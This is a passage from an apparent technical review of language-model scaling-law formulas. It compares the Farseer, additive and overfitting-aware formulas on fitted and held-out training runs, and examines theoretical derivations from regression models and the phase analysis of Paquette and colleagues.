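2. If the loss at a fixed size is a power law plus a floor, the differences are also a power law in D, with the same exponent. Plotted on logarithmic axes, they did form nearly straight lines (average R² of 0.98). The slope and height of each line gave β and B for that model size.
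3. They looked for smooth functions of N that came close to these separate values of β and B.
4. They subtracted the fitted data term from every loss, averaged what was left for each model size, and fitted F(N) to the averages.

The result is a set of one-variable fits, like those of Barkeshli and colleagues, linked across model sizes. Separate curves for the 21 sizes in the main grid would need 63 constants. The exponentials in the formula don't come from any theory. In step 3, the team tried several simple functions and kept the ones with the smallest error. That error was only about 15% lower than for plain power laws (0.1125 against 0.1322), though the advantage was clearer for F(N) (0.0011 against 0.0083).

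### Tests by its own team and on code

The team fitted the formula to 21 model sizes from the Farseer grid, the smallest with 201 million non-embedding parameters, and trained each size on 11 to 18 different amounts of data. Across all its experiments, including a grid on mixed English and Chinese text, the project trained about 1,000 models and used roughly 3 million GPU-hours.

The team then predicted the losses of runs outside the grid, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters. The Farseer formula's errors ranged from 0.26% to 0.72% and averaged 0.50%, while the additive formula's averaged 2.68%. Farseer's average error was therefore about 81% lower. The abstract of *Predictable Scale* calls this a 433% reduction, but that figure is how much larger the additive formula's error was than Farseer's.

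This is a large improvement, but over a fairly short extrapolation. The largest test model has about four times as many parameters as the largest in the grid, and *Practical Scaling Laws* puts the far test runs at 1.7 to 5.4 times the grid's highest compute. Accuracy also depended on including large models in the fit. When the fit used models of up to 1.9 billion parameters, the error for 6.4-billion-parameter models was 0.60%. Adding models of up to 5.4 billion parameters cut it to 0.06%.

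The fitting procedure mattered as much as the formula. When the team used the usual method of fitting all nine constants of the more elaborate formula at once, the errors were about ten times larger than with the step-by-step method, even after more than 30,000 searches from different starting points. The additive formula did slightly better with the usual method, so the team fitted it that way for the comparison.

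*Predictable Scale* also reports that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises steadily with compute, and notes that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 follow the same trend. The models' agreement is weak support, because developers often overtrain models to make them cheaper to run. Videau and colleagues estimated the best ratio on the Farseer grid without a formula and found that it fell as compute increased.

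In October 2025, Luo and colleagues fitted both formulas to their 117 runs on computer code. The mean relative error was 0.82% for the Farseer formula and 1.03% for the additive one, which is a modest gain from four more constants on the runs used for the fit. The three larger models they trained as a check separate the formulas more clearly:

| Tokens per parameter | Measured loss | Farseer prediction | Farseer error | Additive error |
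|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2568 | 0.2593 | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| 150 | 0.2538 | 0.2535 | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| 424 | 0.2585 | 0.2558 | 1.0% | 1.7% |

The Farseer formula's predictions were closer than the additive formula's for all three models, and almost exact for the best one. But both formulas ranked the other two models in the wrong order, with Farseer doing so by a slightly wider margin. At least in this one comparison, making the data term depend on model size didn't correct the tendency to overestimate the benefit of extreme overtraining.

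### The same formula refitted by others

Videau and colleagues fitted the additive, Farseer and coupled formulas with one common procedure, a direct search over all the constants. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error for fits to the full grids and to their cheap edges, with the additive formula's before the arrow and the Farseer formula's after it:

| Runs in the fit | Inside the range | Larger models | More data | Far |
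|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer, full grid | 0.77 → 1.73 | 1.48 → 2.37 | 1.98 → 4.13 | 2.46 → 2.43 |
| SK-Grid, full grid | 0.81 → 1.66 | 0.83 → 0.90 | 1.44 → 4.45 | 5.17 → 3.98 |
| Farseer, cheap edges | 2.51 → 1.81 | 4.32 → 2.07 | 3.29 → 2.52 | 9.82 → 2.37 |
| SK-Grid, cheap edges | 2.19 → 0.82 | 6.09 → 1.19 | 3.63 → 2.66 | 14.63 → 4.64 |

On the full grids, the formula with nine constants was mostly less accurate than the one with five, even on the Farseer team's own runs. It was also less accurate on the original Chinchilla runs. It was consistently more accurate on the low-compute edges of the grids. It was also more accurate when Videau and colleagues held out the runs that used the most compute at each ratio of tokens to parameters, with an average error of 0.80%, compared with 2.34% for the formula with five constants.

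They offer two explanations: extra constants don't help unless the formula has the right kind of interaction between size and data, and the Farseer formula is harder to fit. They tried several search algorithms and the Farseer team's step-by-step method, which needs evenly spaced amounts of data for every model size and so doesn't suit scattered or incomplete grids. That method made no significant difference in most tests, but for larger amounts of data it reduced the error to about the coupled formula's 0.88%, well below the additive formula's 1.98%.

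The table suggests that the search was at fault. For larger amounts of data, the Farseer formula predicted better when fitted to the low-compute edges of the grid than when fitted to the full grid (2.52% against 4.13% on Farseer, and 2.66% against 4.45% on SK-Grid). Fitting to more of the loss surface shouldn't make a formula predict that much worse if the fit is good. The limits on the search may have contributed, because Videau and colleagues kept the constant r in B(N) between −10 and 15, which excludes the −14.0 that Luo and colleagues got in their fit to code.

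Another refit supports this reading. *Practical Scaling Laws* (May 2026) also fits all nine constants directly, using 200 random starting points for the main fit. On the 10% of Farseer grid runs with the most compute, its error was about 0.7%, compared with 2.2% for the additive formula. On the original Chinchilla runs, it was 1.5% compared with 2.3%. The number of starting points can't explain the contrast with Videau and colleagues' results, since they used 2,000.

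The two refits may not have used the same losses, though. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of about 0.88 with the additive constants from Videau and colleagues, and 0.50 bits per character, the measure that *Practical Scaling Laws* also uses, with the Farseer team's constants. The formula can evidently describe the Farseer runs well, but a developer can't rely on an ordinary search to find the right constants.

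### A formula in which a model can be too large

In the additive formula, a larger model always has a lower loss. With very little data this is wrong, because a large model can memorise its training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. In one experiment in *Practical Scaling Laws*, networks trained to recognise handwritten digits from 60,000 images did best at around 250,000 parameters and worse at larger sizes.

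The paper by Bryant and Liu, at the company Arena Physica, proposes this formula:

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c · N^γ/D^δ

D is now the number of unique training examples, and T is the total number the model processes, including repeats. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and gives every possible answer the same probability. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it is ln 32,000, or 10.37 nats. Because L₀ is known in advance, there are eight constants left to fit. L is the lowest validation loss during a run, so the formula assumes that the developer keeps the version of the model that reached it.

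The three terms of h stand for a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. The last term grows with N, so for a fixed amount of unique data there is a best model size even with unlimited training:

N* = (αa · D^δ / (γc))^(1/(α+γ))

Beyond N*, making the model larger raises the loss through overfitting by more than the added capacity lowers it. Chai and Xiong's repetition penalty also grows with model size, but it disappears when a model reads its data only once. The overfitting term remains even then. The argument for this is that large models memorise some examples on a first pass.

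The factor h/(1 + h) is called a saturating wrapper. As h grows, the factor approaches 1 and the loss approaches L₀, whereas the loss predicted by the additive formula grows without limit as N or D approaches zero. When h is small, the factor is almost equal to h. If the model also reads each example once and overfitting is negligible, the formula reduces to the additive one, with A = (L₀ − E)a and B = (L₀ − E)b.

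The formula also makes size and data interact in the direction that Videau and colleagues measured. The wrapper flattens as h grows, so reducing the size term lowers the loss more when the data term is small. The overfitting term has a negative mixed derivative too. This interaction may give the formula an advantage on ordinary language-model runs, where classic overfitting is rare.

### Held-out errors on nine sets of runs

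Bryant and Liu tested the formula on nine sets of training runs, four of their own and five already published. Their own sets covered handwritten digits, small photographs in 100 categories, simulated fluid flow through porous material, and simple children's stories from the TinyStories dataset. They used a different type of network for each, and the training took about 206 GPU-hours in total. Because these runs were small, they could include extreme cases, such as training on the same 10,000 tokens of stories thousands of times.

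They refitted five other formulas for comparison. Besides the additive and Farseer formulas, these were the effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, a curve called M4 that also levels off at L₀, and a broken power law. A broken power law is a line on logarithmic axes whose slope changes at one or more points. With a single break, it is:

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

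The slope is −c₀ well below x = d and −(c₀ + c₁) well above it. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. Each further break adds three constants, so the version with two breaks has nine. Such a curve can level off or even turn upwards, but it has only one input, x.

The table shows the errors on the five published sets when Bryant and Liu held out roughly the tenth of the runs with the most compute. They are root-mean-square errors in the logarithm of the loss, which are close to percentages at this size:

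| Formula | Constants | Original Chinchilla | Farseer | Muennighoff | Gadre | Porian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 9.8 |
| Effective data | 7 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 2.4 | 8.3 |
| Farseer | 9 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 9.8 | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| Broken power law | 9 | 6.7 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| With overfitting term | 8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 6.3 |

The new formula had the lowest error on all five. Counting the paper's own experiments and a second test that held out the largest datasets, it came first in 16 of 18 comparisons, typically with an error about two thirds that of the next-best formula. The win on the Gadre set is weak evidence, because the set has only 35 runs, of which the test held out four, and resampling the runs gave errors anywhere from 0.5% to 9.1%.

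One of the two comparisons the new formula lost was on TinyStories, the only language data in the study that Bryant and Liu generated themselves. These data include the kind of heavy repetition the formula is meant to handle, yet its error in the high-compute test was about 18%, compared with 17% for the additive formula and 8% for the effective-data formula. It did best in the test that held out the largest dataset. The evidence for the new formula is therefore mixed for a developer who plans to repeat scarce text many times.

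### Which extra constants help

The broken power law and the Farseer formula both have nine constants, but the broken power law's error on the Farseer grid was about fifteen times as large. It did no better there than M4, which had only three constants fitted to the runs. Neither the broken power law nor M4 has separate inputs for model size and data, and adding more breaks cannot make up for that. By contrast, Videau and colleagues got large improvements by adding a single constant that couples model size and data.

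Bryant and Liu also removed parts of their formula one at a time. In their own experiments, dropping the overfitting term worsened the predictions most, and dropping the wrapper worsened them slightly. The differences were smaller on the published language-model sets, where replacing N^γ/D^δ with (N/D)^γ, which has one exponent instead of two, lowered the extrapolation error. The published runs mostly don't contain enough information to determine both exponents.

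The original Chinchilla runs can't determine all of the formula's constants. Those models read each token once, so T = D and the formula has two separate terms that shrink as data grows. The fit put β at 1.30, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 5.1, and δ at 0.18, with an interval from 0.08 to 5.1. The estimate of γ was 0.013, so the "overfitting" term hardly depended on model size and was in effect an ordinary data term. It made up 64% of h at the centre of the data.

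These constants still gave the most accurate forecasts of the largest Chinchilla runs. A formula can predict well even if its terms don't measure what their names suggest, as long as the errors in different constants offset each other over the range in question. This fit therefore doesn't show that overfitting causes most of the reducible loss in single-pass training.

To determine the overfitting constants, a developer needs to train models of several sizes on little unique data, repeating the data many times in some runs. These runs take little compute, unlike the very large ones that would determine the floor precisely.

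### The floor depends on the formula

No run in these sets comes close to the floor, so estimates of E vary widely between formulas:

| Runs | Additive formula | Other formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla | 1.82 to 1.91 | 1.85 (coupled), 1.46 (with overfitting term) |
| SK-Grid | 1.75 | 1.14 (coupled) |
| Farseer | 0.45 | 0.03 (coupled) |
| Luo and colleagues' code runs | 0.22 | 0 (Farseer formula) |

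The estimate of 1.46 has a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1.88, so these runs barely constrain the floor when the formula is flexible. For the Porian runs, the same formula gave an estimate of zero, with an interval reaching 2.17. The estimated floor also depends on which runs are used. On SK-Grid, the additive formula's floor was 1.75 with the full grid and 2.16 with only the low-compute edges.

Each formula divides the total loss between the floor and the reducible part according to its own shape, which is also why the coupled formula's floors are lower. The two fits from Luo and colleagues show how far apart the answers can be:

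| Model size and data | Additive formula | Farseer formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion parameters, 128 billion tokens | 0.268 | 0.261 |
| 3.8 billion parameters, unlimited data | 0.231 | 0.177 |
| 1 trillion parameters, unlimited data | 0.220 | 0.014 |

At the edge of the grid the two formulas differ by about 3%. For the trillion-parameter model, one prediction is sixteen times the other.

F(N) is an exponential with no constant added, so it approaches zero as N grows whenever p is negative and q is positive. Any data that made the loss fall with model size in this way would therefore give a floor of zero. For this reason, the fit doesn't support Luo and colleagues' suggestion that a floor of zero may mean there is no theoretical limit to how well models can predict code. A true floor of zero would also mean that a perfect model could predict every token of code with certainty, including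 arbitrary choices such as variable names.

The Farseer formula has a stranger limit when only the model grows. With the constants for ordinary text, β(N) also approaches zero, so the loss approaches 0.002 bits per character regardless of the amount of data. At 10²¹ operations, the formula gives a plausible best size of about 3.9 billion parameters, with a loss of 0.48. But with the same compute, it gives a loss of only 0.16 for a model with 10 trillion parameters trained on 17 million tokens, which in practice would have learned almost nothing. Anyone who uses the formula to choose a model size has to limit the search to sizes near those used to fit it.

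## Which theories lead to an additive formula?

The best theoretical case for the additive formula comes from linear regression, a much simpler problem than language modelling. In one well-studied version, having too few parameters adds a loss term that falls as a power law in N, and having too little training adds one that falls as a power law in D. Theorists have proved that the total loss is a constant plus these two terms, up to constant factors. But that proof is just as compatible with formulas in which size and data interact. Most other theories determine the loss only when either size or data is plentiful.

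### A regression problem with endless directions

*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) and papers by several other groups study roughly the same solvable model. Each input is a list of numbers, one for each of infinitely many independent directions. The correct answer is a weighted sum of these numbers plus some noise. The learner receives only N random mixtures of these numbers, called features, and learns one weight for each, so N is the number of parameters. The loss is the squared error of its answers.

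Two exponents describe the problem, the data complexity κ and the target complexity λ. Direction j has variance j^(−2κ) and true weight j^(−λ). If the learner ignores direction j, the loss increases by the variance times the squared weight, which is j^(−2κ−2λ). The first directions matter most, but learning each further direction still reduces the loss.

In real data, the variances along the main directions roughly follow a power law. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, measured them in a set of small photographs and in Wikipedia text converted to numbers with the language model GPT-2. In both cases the power law held over a few orders of magnitude, starting at about the tenth direction.

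A shortage of parameters then gives a power law in two steps:

1. With N features, the learner can represent about N directions, and at best these are roughly the first N.
2. The directions left out add the sum of j^(−2κ−2λ) over all j above N, which is about N^(−α)/α, with α = 2κ + 2λ − 1.

A shortage of training gives another:

1. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error in direction j by about 1 − γj^(−2κ), where γ is the learning rate. Learning direction j therefore takes about j^(2κ)/γ steps.
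2. After t steps, the learner has learned about the first (γt)^(1/2κ) directions.
3. The directions not yet learned leave a loss proportional to t^(−β), with β = α/(2κ).
4. If every step uses a fresh example, t is also the amount of data, D.

For example, suppose 2κ = 1.5 and λ = 0, so that α is 0.5 and β is one third. With unlimited training, a learner with 1,000 features reduces its loss from 2.6 to about 0.063. With a learning rate of 1, it needs about 32,000 steps to reach the thousandth direction, and after 1,000 steps it has learned only about 100 directions. The data exponent is smaller than the size exponent because later directions are slower to learn.

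The noisy quadratic of Li and Maddison closely resembles this model, but it uses exactly the first N directions instead of random mixtures.

The argument doesn't depend on regression. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), by Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark, treats learning as the acquisition of separate skills. As Barkeshli and colleagues summarise the idea, a power law in the importance of the skills produces a power law in the loss. In a simple case, skill j comes up with a probability proportional to j^(−p) and takes a fixed number of examples to learn. A model then learns about the first D^(1/p) skills from D examples, and the others leave a loss proportional to D^(−(p−1)/p). If the model only has room for N skills, the loss from the others is proportional to N^(−(p−1)). These are the exponents of the regression model with 2κ = p and λ = 0.

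### A proof for finite models and finite data

Most results of this kind let one resource grow without limit. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, proved one that holds for every N and D. They assume that:

- the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, with 2κ greater than 1;
- the correct answer really is linear in the input, apart from noise with variance σ²;
- the true weights are random and equally large on average in every direction, so λ = 0;
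- the learner makes one pass over the data by stochastic gradient descent and halves its learning rate at regular intervals.

With high probability over the choice of features, the expected loss for a constant initial learning rate is then:

L = σ² + Θ(1/N^(2κ−1)) + Θ(1/D′^((2κ−1)/2κ))

Here D′ is D divided by its logarithm, and Θ(x) is a quantity that always lies between two fixed multiples of x. The noise σ² corresponds to the irreducible loss. This result comes closest to deriving the additive formula, and other researchers cite it as a derivation. For instance, *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) calls it rigorous and restates it as a size term plus a data term plus E.

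Lin and colleagues wanted to explain why the Chinchilla formula lacks the variance term familiar from statistics. Their risk decomposition is finer than Hoffmann's because it splits the training gap into bias, which comes from directions not yet learned, and variance, which comes from fitting the noise in a particular sample. Variance normally grows with the number of parameters, so larger models should eventually do worse. In a single pass, however, the learner learns very little about the later directions, so it doesn't fit the noise in them. Its variance is proportional to the number of directions it has learned divided by D′, and that number is at most D′^(1/2κ).

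Lin and colleagues describe this variance as higher order, meaning that it shrinks faster than the other terms. But in their own formula, for a large model with a constant learning rate, it falls with the same power of D as the data term, so it is absorbed into the constant factors and need not be negligible. Their explanation still accounts for what happens when text is repeated. Several passes over the same text let a model fit more of the noise, and they suggest that this is why Muennighoff and colleagues needed a different formula for repeated data.

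In simulations, the additive formula recovered nearly the predicted exponents:

| 2κ | Size exponent, predicted | Size exponent, fitted | Data exponent, predicted | Data exponent, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

This is good evidence for the two power laws but weaker evidence for adding them, because runs in which one resource is scarce largely determine the exponents, whichever formula combines the two laws.

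The theorem fits the Chinchilla exponents less well. Lin and colleagues extend it to a range of other values of λ, but in every case they cover, β is at most α/(1+α), even with the best learning rate. With the refitted α of 0.348, β could be no higher than 0.26, but the refitted β is 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. Without noise in the answers, β only has to be smaller than α.

A β below α also means that data should grow faster than model size as compute increases. Bordelon and colleagues note that this agrees with the small asymmetry in the 2022 paper. But the asymmetry was clearest in the additive fit, and it disappeared when Besiroglu and colleagues corrected that fit.

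### Theories of one scarce resource

Bordelon and colleagues treat training time and dataset size as separate resources, since a model can train on the same data many times. Using methods from statistical physics, they derive a power law for each of training time, dataset size and model size, which holds when the other two are unlimited. For all but very easy tasks, the exponents for dataset size and model size are equal, and the one for training time is smaller.

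To find the best split of compute, they then need the loss when two resources are limited at once. They approximate it by adding the power laws and a constant, citing Hoffmann and colleagues. Because they derive only the power laws from their theory and take the sum from the Chinchilla paper, their result isn't independent support for additivity.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) derive power laws geometrically in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. They assume that the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface. A model in effect cuts this surface into small regions and makes a separate prediction in each. Either more parameters or more examples allow more regions. Halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many, so the exponent is proportional to 1/d. Barkeshli and colleagues object that this doesn't seem to apply to text, because sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious smooth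 surface.

The argument covers the resource that limits the model's performance. Bahri and colleagues find a different law for the other resource. If a model of fixed size already has plenty of data, the gap between its loss and the limit it approaches shrinks in proportion to 1/D, whatever the data look like. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses that the two kinds of law always occur together, with an exponent that depends on the task for the scarce resource and an exponent of 1 for the plentiful one.

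In the additive formula, the data term falls as 1/D^β for every model, however small. With β at 0.366, ten times the data shrinks the gap between a model's loss and its limit by a factor of 2.3, whereas a 1/D law shrinks it by a factor of ten. The 1/D law describes training to completion on a fixed dataset, so it need not hold for a single pass over the data. But it counts against the idea that scaling theories in general lead to an additive formula.

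Maloney and colleagues go further and solve their model when both resources are finite but large. Without noise in the answers or any penalty on large weights, the loss is:

L = F(n)/(1 − n/m)

Here n is the smaller of N and D, m is the larger, D is the number of training examples, and F is approximately a power law. The loss depends mainly on the scarcer resource, and the other only adds a correction. With ten times as many examples as parameters, the loss is 11% higher than it would be with unlimited data. If F falls with an exponent of 0.5, adding the two power laws would make it 32% higher. The formula diverges when N and D are equal, because the learner overfits its sample, but a suitable penalty removes this problem. Maloney and colleagues set out to explain Kaplan's coupled formula, not a sum.

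### A theory that fixes both exponents

In these theories, the exponents depend on the data. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that for current language models they don't. They build on three earlier papers, each of which gives a mechanism for one part of the loss:

- **Training time.** A model turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities with a function called softmax. As the correct probabilities become more concentrated on a few tokens, the gradients shrink, and the loss falls as the cube root of training time.
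- **Width.** A model represents each token with a list of m numbers but has to store more than m features, so the features interfere with one another. The resulting loss is proportional to 1/m.
- **Depth.** The ℓ layers of a model do similar work, and together they average out their errors. This leaves a loss proportional to 1/ℓ.

The number of parameters is about 12m²ℓ. For a fixed number of parameters, the width and depth terms are smallest when m is a fixed multiple of ℓ. Both then grow as N^(1/3), so the two terms combine into one proportional to 1/N^(1/3). In a single pass, training time is roughly proportional to D. The result is the additive formula with both exponents set to one third:

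L = E + A/N^(1/3) + B/D^(1/3)

That leaves only three constants to fit. Liu and Gore fit them to 235 of the 245 recovered Chinchilla runs and get E = 1.762, A = 374 and B = 1,076. With these values, the formula predicts a loss of 1.95 for Chinchilla itself, between the 1.92 from the 2022 constants and the 1.97 from the refitted ones. Because the exponents are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)³, or about 24, at every compute budget.

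The refitted Chinchilla exponents are both within two standard errors of one third. When Liu and Gore let the exponents vary, they got 0.34 for data, 0.87 for width and 0.97 for depth. The theory predicts 0.33, 1 and 1. On the Farseer grid, the data exponent was 0.35 and the size exponent was 0.30. Liu and Gore call these results broadly consistent with the theory, although the Farseer size exponent is about three standard errors too low.

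Liu and Gore's choice of runs makes the agreement look somewhat firmer than it is. They left out the 10 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest losses, because the theory describes only well-trained models. They picked the cut-offs that made the constants seem most certain. The constants also depend on how they apply the theory. When they fit width and depth separately to the same 235 Chinchilla runs, the best ratio is 36 tokens per parameter instead of 24.

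Computer code is a harder case. Luo and colleagues found exponents of 0.49 for size and 0.30 for data, whereas Liu and Gore expect different training data to change A and B but leave the exponents almost unchanged. The estimates for code may be imprecise, but a size exponent of 0.49 is far from one third.

Even if the exponents are right, Liu and Gore assume the sum rather than derive it. They attribute each term to a separate mechanism and treat any interaction as a smaller correction that fades as models grow. Their plots don't test this assumption, because each one shows a power law after the other fitted terms have been subtracted from the loss.

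### One pair of limits, many formulas

Suppose a model of a certain size would have a reducible loss of 0.10 with unlimited data, and an infinitely large model would also have 0.10 with the available data. A theory that describes only these two limits doesn't determine the loss when model size and data are both limited. The additive formula gives 0.20, a formula with coupling exponent k gives 0.10 · 2^k (about 0.13 for k = 0.4), and a formula in which only the scarcer resource matters gives 0.10.

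The proof by Lin and colleagues also leaves open whether the terms add or only the larger one counts. It holds only up to constant factors, and the sum of two positive numbers is always between one and two times the larger. At one point, Lin and colleagues rewrite the sum of their two power laws as a bottleneck, a power of either the number of features or the number of directions that training can reach, whichever is smaller.

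The simplified version of the regression model, with exactly the first N directions and no noise, can be calculated directly. A direction beyond the first N adds to the loss because the model has no room for it. If training is also too short to learn that direction, the sum of the two limits counts it twice. The overcount is:

Σ(j > N) j^(−2κ−2λ) · (1 − γj^(−2κ))^(2t)

The additive formula would be exact only if this were zero. The table compares the ways of combining the limits, using 2κ = 1.5 and λ = 0 for the regression model:

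| How the limits combine | Limits of 0.10 and 0.10 | Limits of 0.10 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.200 | 0.110 |
| Coupling exponent 0.77 | 0.171 | 0.104 |
| Coupling exponent 0.4 | 0.132 | 0.100 |
| Simplified regression model | 0.115 | 0.100 |
| Scarcer resource only | 0.100 | 0.100 |

So the mechanism that produces both power laws doesn't add them. When the two limits are equal, the simplified model's loss is only 15% above either one, which corresponds to a coupling exponent of about 0.2. Noise and random mixtures would change the figure, but some directions would still be both left out and slow to learn. The discrete-skills picture leads even more directly to the last row. A model learns a skill only if it has enough capacity and enough examples, so the scarcer resource determines how many skills it learns.

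This is easy to overlook because all five rules give nearly the same loss when one resource is much scarcer than the other, as the right-hand column shows. They disagree most when the two shortages are similar, as they are in compute-optimal training. There the evidence has to come from training runs. Videau and colleagues fitted coupling exponents of 0.77 for the original Chinchilla runs and 0.3 to 0.4 for their two main grids.

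### From regression to language

Regression with squared error is very different from predicting tokens with a transformer. The learner's features are fixed at the start, whereas a neural network's features change as it trains. Lin and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to nonlinear models, to inputs that aren't Gaussian, or to Adam, a widely used optimizer. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) fills one gap by working out how power-law variances change when data pass through random mixing and a nonlinear layer. However, that layer is random, so the result doesn't cover learned features.

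Bordelon and colleagues tested how much learned features matter by training networks to tell pictures of living things from pictures of objects. When they kept the networks close to linear, the theory correctly predicted that the loss would fall with compute C as C^(−0.05). Ordinary networks, which were free to learn new features, improved at a substantially different rate. At least in this test, the theory explained why there was a power law but gave the wrong exponent for a realistic network.

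Barkeshli and colleagues question whether power laws in the data are needed. They generated a random graph with 8,192 nodes and 53,292 links, in which every possible link was equally likely to exist. A walker follows links chosen with equal probability at each node, and the list of nodes it visits serves as text. Nothing in the graph or the walks follows a power law. To predict the next node, a model only has to learn which nodes are linked.

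Two-layer transformers trained on these walks still had power-law losses. A power law plus a floor had a squared error about 24 times smaller than an exponential curve when the amount of data varied, and about 7 times smaller when model size varied. Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data gradually more like language:

| Training data | Mean size exponent | Mean data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on the random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
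| Text in which each token depends only on the one before | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |

These experiments show that power-law data can't be the only source of power-law losses. Such data could still be the source for language, since word frequencies in text follow a power law. But when the graph's links followed a power law, so that a few nodes had far more links than the rest, the loss curves looked much the same, and the power law in model size fitted slightly worse.

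The falling size exponents don't necessarily contradict Liu and Gore's fixed ones, because their theory applies when a few next tokens are much more likely than the rest. A walker on the random graph has about 13 equally likely moves at a typical node.

The additive formula requires both the data exponent and the coefficient B to be the same for every model size. On the random graph, the exponent was almost the same for every size, with a standard deviation of 0.014, but equal exponents alone don't imply that B is constant too.

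## Which solvable models contradict it?

The regression model that gives the additive formula its best theoretical support can also contradict it. In *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024) studied this model over a wider range of learning problems and found two more terms in the loss. One of them depends on both model size and training length, and for some problems leaving it out gives the wrong growth rate for the compute-optimal model size. Barkeshli and colleagues cite this paper when they write that the additive formula is in some cases "at odds with theoretical results in simple models". They are right about those cases, but the two-term form holds for one group of problems, and the term that causes the conflict comes from random mixing of the learner's inputs, which a transformer need not have.

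### Four terms instead of two

As in the previous section, the learner uses N random mixtures of infinitely many directions, where direction j has variance j^(−2κ) and true weight j^(−λ). It makes one pass over the data by stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate. The correct answers contain no noise, so the floor E is zero. Each update uses one example, so the number of steps equals D, the amount of data.

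For κ above 0.5, the loss is, up to constant factors:

L ≈ 1/D^((2κ+2λ−1)/2κ) + 1/N^τ + 1/(N · D^(1−1/2κ)) + 1/D^(2−1/2κ)

Here τ is 2κ+2λ−1 or 2κ, whichever is smaller. From left to right, the terms are:

- The time term, which comes from directions the learner has not yet had time to learn. It is the data term of the previous section.
- The size term, which comes from the part of the correct answer that no weights on N features can reproduce. With random mixtures, the learner can't represent even the first direction exactly, and this is why τ never exceeds 2κ.
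- The cross term, which also comes from the mixing. A small part of each leading direction ends up spread over many combinations of features that train very slowly. More parameters make this part smaller and more training gradually removes it, so the term contains both N and D. It appears only when λ is above 0.5.
- The noise term, which comes from basing each update on very few examples. Every update moves the weights partly in the wrong direction, and later updates correct most of the error.

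Paquette and colleagues proved these power laws for an approximation that replaces the random mixing with a fixed quantity. In simulations the approximation matched real training almost exactly, but they did not prove that it always does.

### The phases

The values of κ and λ determine which terms matter. Paquette and colleagues divide the possibilities into four phases, some with subphases. Compute C is N times D here, because the factor of 6 doesn't affect the exponents.

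| Phase | κ | λ | Terms that matter | Best model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Time, size | C^(1/(2κ+1)) |
| Ib | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Time, size | C^0.5 |
| Ic | Below 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Time, size | Depends on κ and λ |
| II | Above 0.5 | Between 0.5 and κ | Time, cross, size | C^(λ/(κ+λ)) |
| III | Above 0.5 | Above κ | Noise, cross, size | C^0.5 |
| IVa | 0.29 to 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Time, noise, size | C^0.5 |
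| IVb | 0.25 to 0.29 | Above 0.5 | Time, noise, size | Depends on κ and λ |

If κ and λ add up to less than 0.5, the loss doesn't follow a power law at all.

Two other theoretical analyses, including the proof by Lin and colleagues, had used only the time and size terms. Paquette and colleagues report that those analyses' compute-optimal results match their own only in Phase Ia. The main case in Lin and colleagues' proof, with λ = 0 and κ above 0.5, lies in this phase, so the two results are compatible.

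Two-term analyses fail in Phases Ib and Ic, even though only the time and size terms matter there, because the time term depends on N as well as D. When κ is below 0.5, the total variance across directions grows with the model, and training becomes unstable unless the learning rate shrinks as N grows. A lower learning rate slows training, so N enters the time term. With κ = 0.4 and λ = 0.3, for example, the size term is 1/N^0.4 and the time term is N^0.1/D^0.5, so the loss isn't additive in N and D.

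The best model size grows as C^0.5 in three of the seven regions, which together cover a large part of the range. In Phase III, this happens because the noise term is N/D times the cross term for any κ and λ. The best allocation is where the two terms are equal, which is at N = D, so parameters and data grow at the same rate.

Two of the three methods in the Chinchilla paper also gave exponents very close to 0.5. Paquette and colleagues suggest that an exponent of 0.5 could be a universal law. This agreement isn't evidence against the additive formula, which gives the same exponent whenever α = β.

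### A case where two terms give the wrong answer

Take κ = 1 and λ = 0.75, which is in Phase II. The time term is 1/D^1.25, the size term is 1/N² and the cross term is 1/(N·D^0.5). The noise term, 1/D^1.5, is always smaller than the time term and can be ignored. With every constant factor set to 1, a model with 1,000 parameters has these losses, in millionths:

| Training examples | Time term | Cross term | Size term |
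|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 178 | 32 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 1 | 1 |

The loss falls quickly up to about 10,000 examples. Between 10,000 and a million, the cross term is the largest of the three and the loss falls only as 1/D^0.5. After that, the loss is almost as low as the model can reach.

An analysis with only the time and size terms leaves out the slow middle stretch. It puts the best allocation where those two terms are equal:

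1. 1/N² = 1/D^1.25, so D = N^1.6.
2. Since C = ND, N grows as C^0.385.
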